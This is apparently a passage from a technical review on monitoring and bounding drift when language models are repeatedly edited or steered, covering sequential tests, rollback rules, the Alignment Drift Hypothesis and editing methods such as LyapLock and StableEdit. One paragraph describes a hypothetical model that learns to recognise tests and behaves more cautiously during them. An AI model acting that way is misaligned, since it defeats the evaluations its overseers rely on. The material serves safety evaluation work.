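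Maintainers often want positive evidence that a change is small. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, provide a test with three possible results: improved, worsened, or changed by less than a tolerance. A language model judges every reply, and people label a sample to correct the judge's errors. In simulations with 3,000 free-text answers and a tolerance of five points, the test needed between 128 and 1,535 human labels.

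Zhou and colleagues also replayed real model updates on a set of exam questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Random sampling without the judge took 5.4 times as many labels as their method, and the method from *Pay Only for Disagreement* took 6.7 times as many. Sampling mainly where the judge was unsure did worst, at 9.5 times, because each label from a rarely sampled group has to stand for many others. A single confident mistake by the judge could then wipe out the test's wealth, so the test can only place small bets. A team that uses a judge should therefore also check replies the judge is confident about.

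### Stopping rules

A team has to use its test results to decide whether to stop making changes. Suppose the support team allows the "admits ignorance" score to fall by at most five points from version 0. It tests each version on 300 unanswerable questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

| Rule | The team stops when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The measured drop exceeds 5 points | Ignores noise |
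| Upper confidence limit | A drop of more than 5 points is still plausible | Blocks harmless changes if the test is small |
| Slope alarm | The scores show a significant downward trend | Slow, and blind to sudden breaks |
| Drift-to-action controller | The upper limit is too high, after which a program chooses the response | Needs labels and a price for every action |

A fixed threshold, such as the 0.44 for the Goal Drift Index, misses a true drop of exactly five points half the time. Using an upper confidence limit instead means accepting a change only if the data rule out a drop that large. With 300 questions, a single test at the 95% level requires a measured drop below 2.2 points, and an unchanged model passes 89% of the time. With 100 questions, it passes only about half the time. For repeated tests, the limit has to be anytime-valid, meaning that it stays reliable however often it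 is checked. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor an error rate against a threshold in this way.

A slope alarm is useful mainly for slow drift. At this noise level, detecting a drift of one point per cycle takes seven cycles, by which time the model has passed the five-point limit. A drift of a quarter of a point per cycle takes 17 cycles to detect, but by then the model has lost only about four points.

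Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) automate both the measurement and the decision in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*. Their controller estimates the type of drift from label-free signals such as the model's uncertainty. It also has people label a random sample of recent cases, then computes an anytime-valid upper limit on the current error rate. While that limit is below 20%, the controller chooses among low-cost responses. Above 20%, it hands cases to a person and schedules a rollback or retraining. The researchers assign a cost, in their own units, of 0.05 to a label, 0.3 to a handoff, 1.5 to a rollback and 12 to retraining.

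The table shows their results on a stream of medical images from different hospitals. Times are in steps of the stream.

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Time to detect drift | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
| Controller without the upper limit | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
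| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

The alarm-only system detected drift almost as quickly as the full controller but took more than three times as long to recover, because its alarm didn't trigger a response. Teams should therefore agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm.

The costs and times themselves don't carry over to edited language models. Lamaakal and colleagues tested image classifiers whose inputs changed, and an older version of such a classifier may do no better on the new inputs. Reverting to an earlier version is much more likely to help when a team's own edits caused the drift.

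### Continue, test more or roll back

The support team has just released version 12 and still uses its five-point limit. It plans to make up to twenty changes, checking each at most twice, so it divides the 5% error rate by 40. The plausible range then extends 3.02 standard errors on either side of the measured drop. The team continues if the whole range is below five points, rolls back if the whole range is above five points, and otherwise tests more.

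On the first 300 questions, version 12 admits ignorance six points less often than version 0. The plausible range runs from 0.8 to 11.2 points, so the team has to test more. Until it knows the answer, it can send customers' questions to a person when the documentation search finds nothing. After 1,200 questions in total, the range extends 2.6 points either side of the result:

| Drop on 1,200 questions | Plausible range | Decision |
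|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −0.6 to 4.6 | Continue |
| 5 points | 2.4 to 7.6 | Still unclear, so return to the last version that passed |
| 8 points | 5.4 to 10.6 | Roll back |

Rolling back can cost less than further testing. At Lamaakal and colleagues' prices, 900 more human labels would cost 45 units, thirty times as much as a rollback, so a team in that position should roll back first and investigate afterwards. With an automatic judge, the extra test may cost very little.

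The team must also decide how far to go back. If version 11 was already seven points below the baseline, undoing the latest change recovers only one point. The team can then test a saved version from the middle of the series and keep halving the interval until it finds the latest version within the limit.

For weight edits, it should restore that version's weights and redo the corrections it still needs. Subtracting one edit from the middle of the series is riskier, because the editor computed the later edits with that one in place. A steering vector is easier to remove, though conversations already under way need restarting.

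### When changes are chosen because they pass

All these rules depend on a good score meaning good behaviour. The score is weaker evidence of that when developers try many changes and keep those that pass. Some of those will have passed by luck, and developers use what they learned from earlier results to make later changes.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* They had a language model spend 200 rounds improving a program that classifies types of forest. The model proposed up to eight changes per round, and every round used the same 2,000 test cases. When the loop kept whichever change scored best, it accepted about 390 changes over 30 runs, and 75 of them brought no improvement or made the program worse on 50,000 unseen cases. REUSE, the researchers' own method, accepted no such changes. It tells the model only whether a change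 was accepted, and it sets a bar strict enough for every sequence of earlier decisions that could have occurred.

The damage was modest, however. The loop that kept the best score still improved the program by seven points, and the reused test overstated the gain by only 0.4 points. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level cut false improvements from 75 to 4. Dividing the 5% among all possible comparisons eliminated them but also blocked most of the progress. Most of the false improvements therefore came from accepting changes on noisy evidence, which is easier to fix than overfitting to a reused test. Sun and colleagues also note that studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theory allows.

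The study of evolving AI analysts also found mixed results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in a row to a system that decides whether two drug products are equivalent. The system was allowed to declare equivalence wrongly in at most 5% of cases. When the researchers checked updates on a fixed set of simulated studies, 4 of 20 runs deployed a version that exceeded this limit. When they froze each version before simulating new studies to test it, none did. In a second system, which analyses product experiments, the fixed set worked just as well because it happened to cover the situations where the harmful updates failed.

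### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Fresh test cases prevent a model from fitting particular prompts, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, a politeness test doesn't measure honesty, no matter how many new prompts it uses.

This gap is the starting point for the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed in 2025 on the basis of argument rather than experiment. Under this hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned (behaving as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developers select modifications that look aligned on fixed and unreliable measures.

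The argument depends on three premises: modifications have side effects, the measures miss some of them, and nothing else counteracts the ones they miss. Selecting changes by their measured score then doesn't restrain an unmeasured trait, which can wander like the random walk described earlier. If the changes that score well also tend to lower the trait, the trait declines steadily.

As worded, the hypothesis covers only measures that are both fixed and unreliable, so it does not apply to developers who have reliable measures or who keep improving them as the model changes.

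One objection is that the unmeasured trait may improve along with the measured one. If honesty about prices and honesty about refunds depend on the same mechanism in the model, selecting for one also protects the other. A well-aligned model might also help its developers notice and correct drift, which would provide the missing corrective pressure. Another problem is that "enough modifications" is not a specific number. Without an estimate of how fast drift accumulates, a model that is still aligned after 1,000 changes doesn't count against the hypothesis, and a team planning twenty price corrections can't tell whether to worry.

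Measurements support some of the premises. Ong and colleagues found side effects in steered models, which shows that interventions have effects well beyond the intended ones. The scores of Kaplan's fine-tuned models barely moved while the models were reasoning, which shows that a measure can miss a large change. But none of the experiments described here follows an aligned model through a long series of changes selected on imperfect tests to see whether it becomes misaligned.

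The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that keep learning from their users. Such a model might learn that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and so refuse less and less. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. These scenarios are hypothetical. The article suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state before it needs retesting.

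### Held-out tests, fresh prompts and older versions

A team can keep one set of prompts out of development and use it only to check the result of many changes. This protection weakens when someone rejects a change because of its score on the held-out set, since the set is then being used to select changes. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" to the developers, as REUSE does, slows this weakening.

A held-out set also leaves less data for choosing changes. *BRIDGE* (2026) reduces this problem by using one part of the labelled data to choose an update and another to evaluate it. With models for tabular data, this method deployed 1.1 to 1.9 times as many worthwhile updates as using an ordinary held-out set from the same data.

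Refreshed prompts solve the reuse problem more fully, but someone has to write them. The drug-study researchers could simulate as many new test cases as they liked because their simulation defined the right answer. A support team can't generate realistic unanswerable questions as easily, and questions written by a language model may all miss the same kinds of failure.

Comparing each new version only with the original model doesn't protect later gains. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, proposed versions of a medical classifier improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. A policy that compared each version only with the original performed about as badly as approving everything. The policies that controlled gradual decline approved a new version only if it was acceptable compared with every previously approved version. That takes more comparisons, so some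 good changes will fail or wait longer for approval.

People must search for failures to find changes in behaviours that no test covers. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues developed a betting test for such searches, in which the auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results. It can sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 cases. But a pass shows only that the model withstood that auditor's search. The researchers prove that it supports a general claim only if the search would eventually have found any weakness that exists. When a search finds a new problem, the team can write a test for it and run that test on every saved version to see when the problem began.

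## Keeping repeated interventions within bounds

Tests can reveal drift but don't slow it. Several editing and steering methods try to slow it by limiting a proxy for behavioural change, such as the size of the edited matrix, the damage to a sample of old outputs, the overlap between edits or the share of tokens that a steering vector changes. A team needs to know which proxy a method limits and how closely behaviour follows it.

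### Norm anchoring

Liu and colleagues break the feedback loop between longer new values and a growing matrix with one extra line of code. They first work out 1,000 pilot edits on the unedited model and record the typical length τ of the new values, which is about 5.3 for Llama3-8B. Then, whenever the editor finds a new value u, they replace it with

u_new = τ · u / ‖u‖.

This keeps the direction and fixes the length. A vector of length 10.6, for example, would be halved.

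New values no longer grow with the matrix, so the slope s_new in the norm recursion is zero. The growth factor R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old) becomes 1 − K · s_old, which was between 0 and 1 in the measured range. An edit shrinks the matrix if the old value was longer than τ and enlarges it if the old value was shorter, so the norm settles. Ordinary weight editing lacks this kind of contraction, but it applies to the norm and not to a behaviour score.

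Adding norm anchoring to four editors on Llama3-8B raised their average edit success from 51.9% to 89.3%. This score combines three CounterFact measures: whether the edit works, whether it works when rephrased, and whether neighbouring facts stay intact. The gain looks large because Liu and colleagues measured it at the point where each editor had collapsed without anchoring. For single edits to a fresh model, anchoring changed the score by only about one point, so a team making twenty corrections would probably notice little difference.

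Anchoring doesn't always prevent collapse. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without anchoring, but with it had not collapsed when the test ended at 20,877. Anchoring only delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500, even though it suppressed the rapid growth of the norm.

The method takes little extra computing time. The pilot edits took about eight minutes on one H100 graphics card, and the editing time hardly changed. The exact length doesn't matter much, since values of τ from 4.6 to 6.0 gave scores within one point of each other after 4,000 edits.

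Gupta and colleagues restrain the norm differently, by adding a penalty to the formula for the weight update. Their editor, ENCORE, also stops the search for a new value early. It made 10,000 edits in batches of 100 without losing performance on general tasks. When Liu and colleagues used it to make one edit at a time, it collapsed after about 25,000 edits. With anchoring added, the edited model still gave the desired answer for 77% of edited facts after 32,541 edits, compared with 5% without anchoring.

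### LyapLock: a running account of damage

*LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the damage to old outputs. It records the original matrix W_0's outputs for a sample of keys. After update t, the preservation loss P_t is the sum of squared differences between the current outputs for those keys and the recorded ones, so it measures the damage accumulated since the start.

MEMIT gives preservation a fixed weight. LyapLock adjusts the weight w_t as it goes, choosing each update to minimize

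editing loss + w_t · P_t,

where the editing loss covers the new facts and all earlier edits. With the researchers' settings, the rule for the next weight simplifies to

w_(t+1) = max(1, w_t + P_t/D − 1).

D is the average loss the developer will allow, set as a multiple of the loss after one edit. Suppose the losses after five updates are 0.8, 1.5, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 times D. The weight starts at 1 and becomes 1, 1.5, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.3. Any excess stays in the weight until later losses fall below D. The solution also contains a term that pulls the sampled outputs back toward their original values, so an update can repair some earlier damage.

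Adding up the changes in the weight over T updates gives a bound:

average loss ≤ D · (1 + (final weight − 1)/T).

If the weight has reached 11 after 100 updates, the average loss has been at most 1.1 times D. The loss from an individual update can still exceed D. The bound is of little use if the weight keeps rising as fast as the number of updates, so a team using LyapLock should log the weight.

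Results for LyapLock after 10,000 edits conflict. Wang and colleagues edited in batches of 100 and report an average editing performance of 94%, compared with 83% for the best earlier method. Their models also kept their general abilities. When Liu and colleagues tested LyapLock on CounterFact, the edited models favoured the new answer over the old one in only 32% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, but preserved 70% to 83% of neighbouring facts. Too much weight on preservation would produce this pattern, because old facts are easy to keep when edits fail. The settings may be the cause, since Liu and colleagues had no official ones for their main models.

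### O-Edit: keeping updates orthogonal

Cai and Cao (2024), in *O-Edit*, try to stop edits from interfering with each other. After each edit they add up all the changes so far and find the main directions in which this total change moves the layer's output. If the columns of B are these directions, each of length 1 and orthogonal to the others, the next edit becomes

ΔW′ = ΔW − BBᵀΔW.

O-Edit+ projects each update so that it writes nothing along the protected directions. A second projection also protects directions estimated from the model's gradients on Wikipedia text, which serve as a proxy for its existing knowledge. Plain O-Edit instead penalizes overlap with protected directions during the search for the new value, so its updates are only approximately orthogonal to them.

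Orthogonal changes move the matrix away from its original state more slowly than changes in a shared direction, but the number of mutually orthogonal directions is limited. The output vectors in both models that Cai and Cao tested have 4,096 entries, so there can be at most 4,096 such directions, and the Wikipedia directions take up some of them.

Orthogonal outputs don't fully protect earlier facts either. Suppose an earlier edit gave the key (1, 0) the output (3, 0), and a new edit for the key (1, 1) writes only along the second output axis. The keys overlap, so the earlier key might now produce (3, 1) rather than (3, 0). AlphaEdit's projection works on the keys instead.

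Cai and Cao report an average performance 4.2 times better than that of existing methods. Some of those methods had already failed, which inflates the ratio. On Mistral-7B, for example, ROME's average CounterFact score fell from 52% after 200 edits to 21% after 500.

### StableEdit: running normalization with ridge regression

StableEdit, the editor that Ma and colleagues built on UltraEdit, processes edits in batches:

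1. For each edit, record the key and the gradient, which shows how the matrix's output would have to change to make the desired answer more likely.
2. Update the running mean and covariance of all gradients so far.
3. Subtract the mean from each new gradient and rescale the result so that the gradients vary about equally in every direction (this is called whitening).
4. Turn the rescaled gradients into target changes y, and choose the ΔW that minimizes Σ‖ΔW k − y‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

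The last step is ridge regression, in which the λ term penalizes large updates. The running mean is the component that all edits share, so removing it should leave unrelated edits pointing in unrelated directions. Measurements on GPT-J support this, as the cosine between consecutive updates stayed close to zero. On Llama-3-8B, the size of the updates stayed bounded, while AlphaEdit's kept growing.

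The accompanying proof limits the expected size of each update but not the total distance from the original matrix, which can keep growing even if all updates are orthogonal. The proof also assumes that the gradients' true mean and covariance change more and more slowly. Ma and colleagues support this assumption by showing that their running estimates stabilise, but running estimates would stabilise anyway because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. For example, a batch that makes up 1% of all gradients so far moves the running mean only 1% of the way toward the batch's own mean.

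StableEdit takes 0.1 seconds per edit, compared with 6 for AlphaEdit. It uses 2,000 practice edits, far more than the support team's twenty changes, but these matter less than its whitening normalization. On Mistral-7B, leaving out the practice edits lowered the success rate from 79% to 77%, and leaving out the whitening lowered it to 75%. A small team could use the variant that only updates the running averages.

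### Why the results for UltraEdit differ

UltraEdit is one of the most stable editors in the study by Ma and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues found that it clearly degraded. Both teams made about 20,000 ZsRE edits to a version of Llama-3-8B:

| | Liu and colleagues' test | Ma and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 19,086 | 20,000 |
| Edits per weight update | 1 | 100 |
| Weight updates | 19,086 | 200 |
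| Edited questions answered as desired | 78% | 90% |
| Rephrased questions answered as desired | 75% | 87% |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 50% | 50% |

The models in the two studies received nearly the same number of edits, but one went through 95 times as many weight updates. If each update counts as one cycle, a limit of 20,000 edits allows 20,000 cycles in one study and 200 in the other.

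In ridge regression, solving for edits separately can change the output much more than solving for them together. Suppose 100 edits share a key of length 1, all have the same target change y, and λ is 10, as in StableEdit. Solving for them together moves the output by 100/(100 + 10) = 0.91 times y. Solving for one alone moves it by 1/(1 + 10) = 0.09 times y, so 100 separate updates add up to 9.1 times y. In practice, the editor computes a new gradient each time, which should reduce the overshoot. Real edits also rarely have identical keys, but many keys overlap.

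Batch size is the most likely explanation, but the model versions differ, and Liu and colleagues used the recommended settings, which may not suit single edits. Some of their figures are also doubtful. UltraEdit's three ZsRE scores for GPT-J match those for Qwen2.5-7B to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying error.

Neither team tested UltraEdit with both batch sizes on the same list of edits. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for AlphaEdit with norm anchoring, using 10,000 ZsRE edits. When they applied 500 edits per update instead of one, the success rate rose from 93% to 94% on Llama3-8B, from 93% to 98% on GPT-J and from 72% to 97% on GPT2-XL. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the model.

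A team should log the number of weight updates, the number of edits in each update and the number of evaluation cycles. It should also test an editor with the batch size the team will use.

### A stable matrix can still behave differently

A matrix can change completely while its norm stays the same, and norm anchoring doesn't prevent this. Each edit still replaces the part of the matrix that responds to the edit's key, so enough edits could in principle overwrite the whole matrix.

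Accurate recall of edited facts doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour is intact either. After Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit with norm anchoring to make 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, 98% of the edits worked. But the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still assigned the right answer a higher probability had fallen from 90% to 60%. The model had also become noticeably worse at recognizing paraphrases.

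LyapLock comes closer to limiting behaviour because it compares outputs with the original ones. But it compares only one layer's outputs, for a sample of keys, and a small difference there can still determine whether the model says "I don't know" or guesses confidently.

| Method | What it limits | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm anchoring | Length of new values, and through it the matrix norm | Pilot edits | The norm is steady, but the distance from W_0 keeps growing |
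| LyapLock | Average damage to sampled outputs | Keeping data on all earlier edits | The preservation weight keeps rising, or new facts don't take hold |
| O-Edit+ | Overlap between updates | Recomputing the protected directions | New edits stop working as directions run out |
| StableEdit | Size of each update and the push that edits share | Practice edits and a running covariance | Successive updates start to point the same way |

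The studies behind these methods tested fact recall and general language tasks, but not honesty, refusal or sycophancy, so a team that adopts one of the methods still needs to run its full set of behavioural tests.

### Steering only where it is needed

A permanently active steering vector normally changes the activations at every token, including those that already fit the desired behaviour. Herbster and colleagues change only the activations that don't fit. They train a simple classifier to distinguish activations in honest replies from those in dishonest ones, which gives a direction and a threshold along it. If a token's activation is above the threshold, they leave it alone. Otherwise, depending on the method, they either move it to a fixed target on the honest side or reflect it across the threshold.

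Suppose the threshold is 2 and the target is 5, the average for honest replies. These invented values show the difference from adding a fixed vector of length 3:

| Original value | Fixed vector | Move to target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| −3 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The mirror method barely changes a token just below the threshold, while the target method moves it much further. Activation capping, described in the background section, makes an even smaller change than the mirror method because it moves the token only as far as the threshold.

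In the multi-turn tests on Llama-3.3-70B described earlier, both methods restored the desired behaviour and kept replies coherent throughout. The mirror method caused the least repetition. In the honesty scenarios, a model steered with it repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest system prompt, while the target method caused more repetition than the mirror method but less than uniform steering.

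Selective steering fails when the threshold is misplaced. On Llama, many tokens in ordinary prompts fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the target method also steered harmless text and reduced the model's general ability. A team can watch for this by logging the share of steered tokens on ordinary prompts.

Unlike the weight-edit methods, selective steering has been tested directly on honesty. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models lie under pressure, the target method raised Llama's honesty score from 54% to 81%, and the mirror method raised it to 76%. The same vector worked on a copy that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, raising its score from 46% to 79% with the target method and 75% with the mirror method. A vector can therefore still work after some changes to the weights, although this test covered one round of fine-tuning, not a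 long series of edits. Herbster and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work.

Another approach fixes the share of tokens to steer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compare several ways of choosing those tokens. Their simpler method, CFP, steers the tokens that fit the target behaviour least. The other, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It computes a steering probability

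p_t = p₀ + a · e_t + b · ē_t,

limits it to between 0 and 1, and then decides at random. Here e_t is how far the current token falls short of the target, ē_t is a running average of recent shortfalls, and p₀ is set so that the overall share comes out right. With p₀ = 0.3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, a token with a shortfall of 1 has a 44% chance of being steered if the recent average is 0.1, and a 72% chance if it is 0.8. A lasting lapse therefore receives more steering than a brief one.

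The table shows results for a steering vector meant to reduce toxicity in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Perplexity measures how surprising the replies are to a language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The last column gives the share of instructions for which a judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repetition score | Preferred to unsteered |
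|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 | 43% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 0.04 | 50% |
| Half, by CFP | 24.5 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Half, by CLABS | 23.9 | 0.01 | 56% |

Steering fewer tokens usually weakens the intended effect, but not by much if the tokens are chosen well. CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect in making replies more fearful or sad while steering about half the tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that its feedback loop is stable, but only for a simplified model in which steering has a linear effect. They tested single replies, so it is unknown whether the gain in fluency lasts over many turns.

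### Rebuilding from the original model

A team can avoid a long series of edits by keeping the original weights, W_0, and a list of current corrections. Whenever the list changes, the team applies the whole list to W_0 in one batch. If the Basic plan's price has changed three times, the batch includes only the latest price. With a single update, the norm-feedback loop can't start, and the order in which the corrections arrived no longer matters.

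Editing is quick for short lists. MEMIT takes about five seconds per edit on an H100, so 500 corrections would take roughly 45 minutes if batch editing takes as long per fact. Testing is the larger burden, because a rebuild changes how all the corrections are written and the team has to run the complete test set again. If the success rate falls as the list grows, the batch has become too large for the editor.

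Rebuilding also helps locate the cause of drift. Suppose the support assistant admitted ignorance 90% of the time at version 0 and 80% after a series of edits. If the rebuilt model scores 88%, most of the drop came from the series, including edits that are now obsolete. If it also scores 80%, the current corrections probably cause the drop, and the team needs different corrections or another editor. None of the studies described here compares a rebuilt model with a sequentially edited one on honesty or refusal, so the team has to run this test itself.

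### Keeping checkpoints and removing old interventions

Checkpoints let a team roll back the model and test older versions. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so twenty versions take about 320 gigabytes. If the editing method changes only one matrix in each of five layers, as MEMIT does in Llama3-8B, saving those matrices takes about 0.6 gigabytes per version. The team should also save the steering vectors, coefficients and decoding settings, along with any state the editing method carries from one edit to the next, such as StableEdit's running averages or LyapLock's preservation weight. A checkpoint is incomplete if the restored model doesn't reproduce its recorded scores within the usual noise.

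Some interventions remain active after they are no longer needed. A steering vector that makes the tone friendlier may be unnecessary once a new system prompt does the same job, but it still affects every reply. Removing it takes a configuration change and another round of tests. The team should remove an obsolete weight edit by rebuilding the model without it.

Removing an old intervention can also change the model's behaviour, because later interventions may have compensated for it. For example, if the team strengthened the assistant's caution to offset a vector that made its tone overconfident, removing the vector could leave the assistant too cautious. If a behaviour moves further from the baseline after the removal, the team should also review the later intervention and test the model with both removed.
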